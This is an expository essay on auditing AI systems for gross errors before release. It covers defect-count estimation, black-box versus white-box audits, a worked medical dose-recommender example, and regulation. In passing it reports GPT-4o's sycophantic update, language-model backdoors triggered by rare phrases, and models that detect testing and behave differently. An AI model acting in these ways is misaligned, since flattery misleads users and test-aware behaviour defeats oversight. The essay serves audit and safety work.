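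The high detection rate applies only to the kinds of flaw the auditor was told to look for. The instructions asked for effects in the wrong direction, misjudged subgroups and abrupt steps, and every planted flaw was one of these three kinds. An auditor can look for them systematically by varying one input at a time and then trying combinations. Those checks are not designed to find, for example, a model that returns the previous patient's risk whenever two requests arrive together. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study does not show what a language model finds when it isn't told what kind of flaw to look for. If the same auditor examined a new stroke model and reported nothing that passed the check, a hospital would have good evidence against large flaws of the three named kinds and very little evidence about any others.

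### Estimating what two searches missed

When separate searches find errors, the overlap between their findings can indicate how many errors are left. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method was first applied to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. It is useful there because inspections can miss many defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review in which inspections found only 57% of defects on average.

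Suppose two teams search the same dose recommender without talking to each other. Team A finds 12 errors and Team B finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. Team B has therefore found half of Team A's errors. If it found half of all the errors, its 10 errors are half of the total, which must be 20. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number both found. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors, so about four remain.

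This formula is biased when the numbers are small, and a common correction by Chapman gives

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1 = 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4.

In simulations by El-Emam and Laitenberger, Chapman's version was the best for two inspectors. It led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never reinspecting. But the estimate is imprecise. In this example, the upper end of an approximate 95% interval is about 25 errors, so zero to nine errors could remain.

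The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Nobody changes the system between the searches.
- Every reported error is real.
- The teams can tell when they have found the same error.
- One team's finding an error makes the other no more or less likely to find it.
- All errors are equally easy to find.

The last assumption is rarely true. Suppose the recommender has 40 errors, 10 of them easy and 30 hard, and each team has a 90% chance of finding an easy one and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average each team finds 12 errors, with 8.4 on both lists, so the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 8.4 ≈ 17. The teams have found about 16 and will conclude that one or two remain, when about 24 do. The overlap is large only because both teams are good at finding the easy errors.

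Real inspections show the same bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates with the known number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also attributes underestimates to assumptions that software does not fully meet. The estimated number of remaining errors is therefore better treated as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

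Two searches by language models are unlikely to be independent, since AI judges tend to repeat each other's mistakes. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much such dependence can matter in a related problem, counting an AI agent's actions that are missing from every log. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs with three logs, but in 10 with only the two logs that had lost records in the same outages.

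Deciding which records match is another weak point. In a simulation by Theodoro, matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, cut the share of intervals that contained the true number from 95% to 40%, and the output showed no sign of the problem. Testers have no exact identifiers for errors. A single rule greatly changed ProbeAgent's groups of failures, and each grouping would produce a different overlap.

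The overlap method also cannot help when both searches find nothing. The basic formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined, and Chapman's version gives an estimate of zero errors however poor the searches were. To learn how much two clean results prove, the teams would have to run their searches on systems with planted flaws.

### What a tester can miss without seeing inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. It recommends white-box access, which lets auditors inspect a model's parameters and internal signals and retrain it. It also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, deployment plans and the developer's own test results.

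Their first argument is that a system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. Guessing works badly for finding a backdoor, a hidden response to a specific trigger. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only after one exact four-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ possible four-word phrases, and a search may find no near misses to guide it. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, as DeepXplore does.

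Casper and colleagues also point out that a black-box tester cannot examine a system's parts separately. If a filter blocks a model's worst answers, the tester sees only the filtered output and learns little about what would happen if the filter failed. A developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access would let auditors retrain a model to see whether it has harmful abilities it normally does not show. With outside-the-box access, they could trace a fault to the training data or choose better tests. For example, if a dose recommender's training records contain no newborns, an auditor would know to start by testing doses for newborns.

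By contrast, Liu and Yang found that giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of their two clean neural networks barely improved its descriptions of them. The descriptions reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it had the weights, compared with 94.7% when it could only query the networks. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison measures how well GPT-6 Astra could describe a model, not how well it could find errors.

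An earlier study, Liu and Yang's *Computation, not weight access* (2026), did compare searches for flaws with and without access to a network's weights. It used small networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. One network had learned from records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra found this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. Its only false alarm on an unbiased version of the network came in a run with the weights.

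GPT-6 Astra also recovered artificial relationships from networks of up to 38,401 weights in all 39 runs with the tool, and it was equally accurate whether or not it had the weights. With the weights but no tool, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights because it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. Liu and Yang conclude that success depended on the ability to compute rather than on access to the weights.

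This does not carry over to large language models. The stroke models had only 25 inputs, which form 300 pairs, so a program can quickly test every input and every pair. The planted flaws also changed the predictions of at least 1% of patients, whereas a backdoor in a language model may respond to only one phrase in 10¹⁶.

GPT-6 Astra also had more information than many outside testers get. The tool returned exact log-odds, while a commercial system might show only "high risk" or "low risk". The instructions described the kind of model, the patients, the training period and the meaning of every input. In Casper and colleagues' terms, some of this is outside-the-box information, and even seeing a language model's output probabilities would count as partial access to its workings.

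Casper and colleagues do not settle the question for large models either. They review what each kind of access makes possible, but an auditor with more tools does not necessarily find more errors. In *AuditBench*, which audited language models, tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with black-box tools. Some tools that worked well on their own helped the agent little, so the result may partly reflect how well the agent used them. A stronger test would plant rare flaws in large models and have equally skilled auditors search for them with and without access to the weights.

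### Explaining or testing

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this problem by using interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow directly, instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In a passage in Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars*, she proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She objects to explaining a black box afterwards because the explanation can only approximate the model. If it matched the model completely, people could use the explanation instead.

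Gross errors are easier to find in an interpretable model. Anyone who reads the weights of a logistic regression can see whether old age lowers the predicted risk, without having to search for it. The stroke data also support Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate. The logistic regressions had an AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes, slightly above the neural networks' 0.789 and 0.791. But those models used 25 neatly recorded facts, and Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, note that transparent models have struggled to match black boxes on some complex tasks. Where transparent models fall short, Rudin's rule would permit a black box, and someone would still have to search it for errors.

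Ghassemi and colleagues would rather test a system thoroughly than explain it. They cite the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which randomised trials have shown to be safe and effective even though scientists still disagree about how it works. They call for rigorous validation of medical AI in as many different populations as possible. Babic and colleagues, also quoted in *The AI/ML Wars*, call explanations of black boxes "fool's gold". They want regulators to ask how a system performs when its intended users operate it, and to rely more on well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices.

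A trial can show whether doctors notice a system's mistakes, which a test of the system alone cannot. But trials cannot replace a targeted search, because they mainly measure averages, as aggregate accuracy does, and usually include too few patients to reveal very rare gross errors.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations, which a second program works out from a black box's inputs and outputs. Heat maps like those in the hip-fracture audit are one example. The researchers accept that these explanations are approximations, but argue that they can still be useful. In a study they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone, because they were better at telling when to overrule it. Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached a judgement either.

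There is also substantial evidence against such explanations. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite studies in which empty explanations raised users' trust about as much as genuine ones, and in which explanation programs produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. A reassuring explanation is therefore poor evidence that a system has no gross errors.

Explanations are more useful for choosing what to test. If a heat map shows that a pneumothorax detector relies on the chest drain, a tester can run the detector on x-rays without drains. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of the stroke models were also post hoc explanations, and unusually faithful ones. On average, they reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's simpler formula. They typically had 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in, but they were useful because a program could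 check them.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for deploying it. Patients rely on surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, because institutions examine surgeons, monitor their results and can withdraw their licences. To show that understanding is not enough, the paper cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazards could be detected from a model's internal signals and how well its outputs responded to them. The paper accepts that looking inside a model may be the most direct way to detect hidden goals, but rejects making this a condition for every use.

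Konrad and colleagues want each specific use to be verified, because a system's ability can change sharply between similar tasks. In one experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. By the same reasoning, finding no gross errors in a dose recommender on adult wards does not justify using it for children. Recent language models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently even in the use that the test was meant to imitate.

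## How should the findings affect the decision to deploy?

Before testing starts, a developer should decide which errors would stop a release. Once a team has a release date and a list of errors, it will be tempted to argue that each error is too odd to matter.

### A release programme for a dose recommender

Suppose a company wants to sell a system that recommends doses of a drug that the kidneys clear. It expects hospitals to request a million recommendations a year. The figures in this example are invented.

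The company first specifies that the software is for adults on hospital wards who are not on dialysis, and that a pharmacist approves every dose. It also decides that an error that could kill or permanently injure a patient will block the release if the company expects it more than once in a million recommendations. For an error that would only delay treatment, the limit is 500 in a million.

Defining a system's use is harder when its functions change after release. *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from a UK programme on regulating medical AI, lists defining and enforcing the intended purpose of such systems as an unresolved problem.

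Next, the company tests the software on 3,000 records drawn at random from hospitals that supplied no training data. The recommended dose is within 10% of the correct one in 99.2% of them, and none of the errors is gross. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 1,000 gross errors per million recommendations, so this test cannot show that the software meets the limit for dangerous errors.

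The company then runs a targeted search with a budget of 20,000 runs and 100 hours of pharmacists' time. It divides the budget in advance between cases that pharmacists suggest, consistency checks and an automated search. Without a fixed budget, a team under time pressure could stop after finding nothing in the first few hours. A fixed budget also makes comparisons between versions fairer, because a longer search tends to find more errors. The company runs the same search on copies with planted flaws to learn how much a clean result would prove.

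The search flags 140 outputs. Staff rerun each input, and two pharmacists independently check each output without knowing which method flagged it. They dismiss 80 as false alarms. The other 60 follow four patterns, which the company grades by harm and frequency.

The worst pattern involves creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Some laboratories report it in micromoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre. A patient with severe kidney disease might have a value of about 350 in the first unit and 4 in the second. The software ignores the unit, so it treats a value of 4 as a sign of excellent kidneys and recommends a full dose. In the hospitals' records, one result in 2,000 uses the second unit, and one in ten of those patients has severe kidney disease. The software failed on all 30 such records in the search, so the company expects the error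 in about

1/2,000 × 1/10 = 1/20,000

of recommendations, or 50 in a million.

| Pattern | Recommendation | Harm if staff follow it | Expected cases per million | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe kidney disease, creatinine in the second unit | Full dose, about five times too high | Possibly fatal | 50 | Delay the release until a fix passes new tests |
| Weight above 250 kg | Four times the maximum dose | Possibly fatal | 2 | Restrict the use: the software refuses patients above 200 kg |
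| Creatinine result missing | 0 mg | Short delay | 200 | Accept, but add a message asking for the result |
| Age typed as 400 instead of 40 | Minus 30 mg | None, because nobody can give a negative dose | 5 | Accept, but add a message asking for the age |

If the company ranked the errors by frequency alone, the missing result would come first, although it is one of the least dangerous problems. Hart (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pathology*, also considers how easily people can detect an error and how long checking takes. Hart argues that a tool with more errors can be more useful than one with fewer if its errors are obvious. A pharmacist will reject a dose of 0 mg or minus 30 mg at a glance. But most patients get the full dose, so it looks wrong only to someone who compares it with the creatinine result and notices the unit. The company therefore can't count on pharmacists to catch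 the most important error in the table.

The company has to repeat much of this work whenever it changes the software. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received software updates. In another 2026 study, 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices had been recalled. That share doesn't measure how many devices make serious errors, because somebody has to notice a problem before a device is recalled.

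### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, when some of its testers disagreed with the test scores. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A single flattering reply is seldom a gross error, but a reply that encouraged a plainly dangerous plan would be.

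The results before release were mostly good. The model generally did well on OpenAI's own test sets. In A/B tests, which compare a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one, people seemed to like it. However, some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it and had not told these testers to look for it.

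OpenAI released the update because the users had reacted positively to it. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

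One reason to distrust the users' approval is that the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured the same approval that the training had encouraged and could not check it independently.

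Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that AI researchers tend to trust measurements over impressions and can easily forget what their measurements leave out. But Lambert notes that new models often behave oddly in ways that are hard to define. A developer that stopped every release over a vague doubt might release very little.

Developers can use a vague doubt to decide where to search. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for conversations that had felt wrong, created variants of them, and compared the old and new models' answers. A few days of this might have produced confirmed examples of the problem and a rough idea of how common it was.

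After the rollback, OpenAI announced that problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a release. Previously, the safety tests that could block a release had focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also committed to acting on testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

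The announcement does not specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether later releases followed the rule. If a model with good scores is released, they can't tell whether the testers had no objections or the company overruled them. For outsiders to tell, OpenAI would have to publish the objections along with the scores.

### Fixes that cover only the known cases

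The company with the dose recommender must now fix the creatinine error. Suppose its engineers notice that all 30 failures came from one laboratory and add a rule to convert that laboratory's results. All 30 records then pass, but the software still ignores units. It will fail again when a hospital switches to another laboratory that uses the second unit, and it may make the same mistake with a weight in pounds.

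*Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an error, which may happen just once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions and so produces recurring errors. Rerunning the 30 records shows that those errors are gone, but only new cases can show whether the failure mode is gone too.

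Suppose the engineers then make the software read the unit. To test this, the company collects 300 new records of patients with severe kidney disease and creatinine in the second unit, from laboratories that did not appear in the search. If the software passes them all, its failure rate on such records is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. These records make up one in 20,000, so the error should now occur at most

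1/100 × 1/20,000 = 1/2,000,000

of the time, or 0.5 times in a million recommendations. This is within the company's limit. Random testing would take six million records to give the same assurance. The calculation covers only the creatinine error, and it assumes that the 300 records are typical of their kind.

Training a system on the failures that testers found can improve it, as the extra photos did for the glasses classifier, but the system may only memorise the right answers to those cases. A perfect score on them would then be little evidence of how well it handles similar cases. The score can also become less informative, though more slowly, if nobody trains on the cases but engineers keep choosing whichever version does best on them.

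The testers can reduce this risk by dividing the confirmed failures at random before the engineers see them. The engineers get one half and a description of the pattern, and the testers keep the other half secret. Even the secret cases lose value with use, because the engineers learn something from each result about what will pass.

New cases for every attempt solve that problem, but a bad version can still pass by luck. Suppose each version fails on 1% of the creatinine records and takes a test of 300 new ones. The chance that it passes is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the engineers submit 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

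1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51.

The company should therefore record every failed attempt and make the test larger after each one.

New cases chosen by the same people may still reflect the same assumptions. A team that has spent weeks on creatinine will think of more creatinine cases, while an outsider may try a weight in pounds. Independent searchers should receive the software and the definition of its use, but not the list of known failures until they have finished. The company can then use the overlap between the two lists to estimate a rough minimum for the number of errors that both searches missed. It should not pay the searchers more for a clean result.

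### Can users catch the errors instead?

A developer might argue that an error needn't delay a release if a professional reviews every output. According to Jan Beger's *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, NEJM AI published a randomised trial of physicians in May 2026 that tested how well such review works.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

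| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The errors affected only three of the six cases. If the scores are averages over all six and both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the loss on the altered cases was about twice what the table shows.

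The trial did not test gross errors directly. The registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as "subtle yet clinically significant", though trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Physicians would presumably catch an error like a dose of minus 30 mg more often. The result is more relevant to an error like the full dose for a patient with kidney failure, which looks ordinary until someone checks it against the patient's record.

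Experienced users catch more of an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated, so these figures may not apply to real use. But users of a real system that made a gross error once in 20,000 cases would have much longer to learn to trust it.

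Warnings can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each case, and scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The colour was based on the average rating from three other language models, so the light could be green for an error that all three missed.

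Beger argues that human review protects patients only while reviewers keep their own judgement, and warns that they may lose skill as they come to rely on a tool. Beger supports this warning with a constructed radiology scenario rather than measurements, but a 75-minute trial can't rule out such a decline.

The company could measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by including some of the known ones in a trial with pharmacists. If the pharmacists stopped 80% of the creatinine errors, 10 of the 50 in a million would remain, which is ten times the company's limit. They would have to stop 98% to meet the limit, and the results above give little reason to expect that from busy staff.

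### What medical trials report about AI errors

Clinical trials could provide better evidence of how often AI systems err and whether staff notice. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a protocol by Kale and colleagues for reviewing what randomised trials of medical AI had found about errors and harm. They screened 11,913 papers and selected 423 to read in full. They planned to write up the findings by July 2024, but the results do not appear to have been published. The journal's page for the protocol lists no articles that cite it.

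Other reviews show that most trial reports contain too little information to answer the question. Under the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline, researchers should describe any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025) found in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* that only 2 of 19 trials did this adequately. Of 21 published trial plans, 5 adequately described how the researchers would look for errors or explained why they would not.

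Trials of newer systems do somewhat better. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports, nearly all on language models, and found that 27 (36%) met every part of the requirement. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI did not do significantly better. Only 17 of the 74 fully described which version of the system was tested, so a hospital often can't tell whether a trial's findings apply to the version it wants to buy.

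Reports also seldom show what clinicians did with the AI's advice. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies. Two had planned structured monitoring for harm, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overruled it. When such a study mentions no serious errors, the researchers may not have looked for them.

Hart proposes that vendors of pathology software publish how their systems perform on damaged tissue, unusual staining, scanning defects and rare patterns, as well as on average. A hospital could then see which difficult cases the vendor had tried and focus its own search for errors on others.

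### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, adopted in 2024, imply a search for gross errors, though the Act does not use that term. Article 9 requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of a system, including those from foreseeable misuse. A provider probably could not identify such risks from average accuracy alone. Providers must also test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds they set beforehand. But the Act does not prescribe a search method or a budget, and the provider chooses the thresholds.

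Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers have to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The two physician trials suggest that making reviewers aware of this tendency will not be enough to prevent it.

The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Since August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to carry out and document such tests. The tests are meant to find large-scale dangers, so a provider could comply without searching for absurd answers to everyday questions.

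The original timetable applied the high-risk rules to most listed uses from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Developers therefore need to check the amended timetable before planning a release.

In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance recommending that developers of AI-enabled devices manage risks throughout a device's life, report performance for relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device after release. Analysing performance by patient group can reveal some gross errors, and risk management implies looking for others, but the guidance does not separately require a targeted search. FDA guidance is not legally binding, although developers who depart from it usually have to justify their approach. Hart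 notes that separate FDA guidance on clinical decision support warns against tools that obscure human judgement or encourage over-reliance.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, comes closest to asking for such a search. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, for example when a sensor works as designed but the software misinterprets a construction zone. It requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can combine simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. The standard leaves developers to justify how much searching is enough, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.
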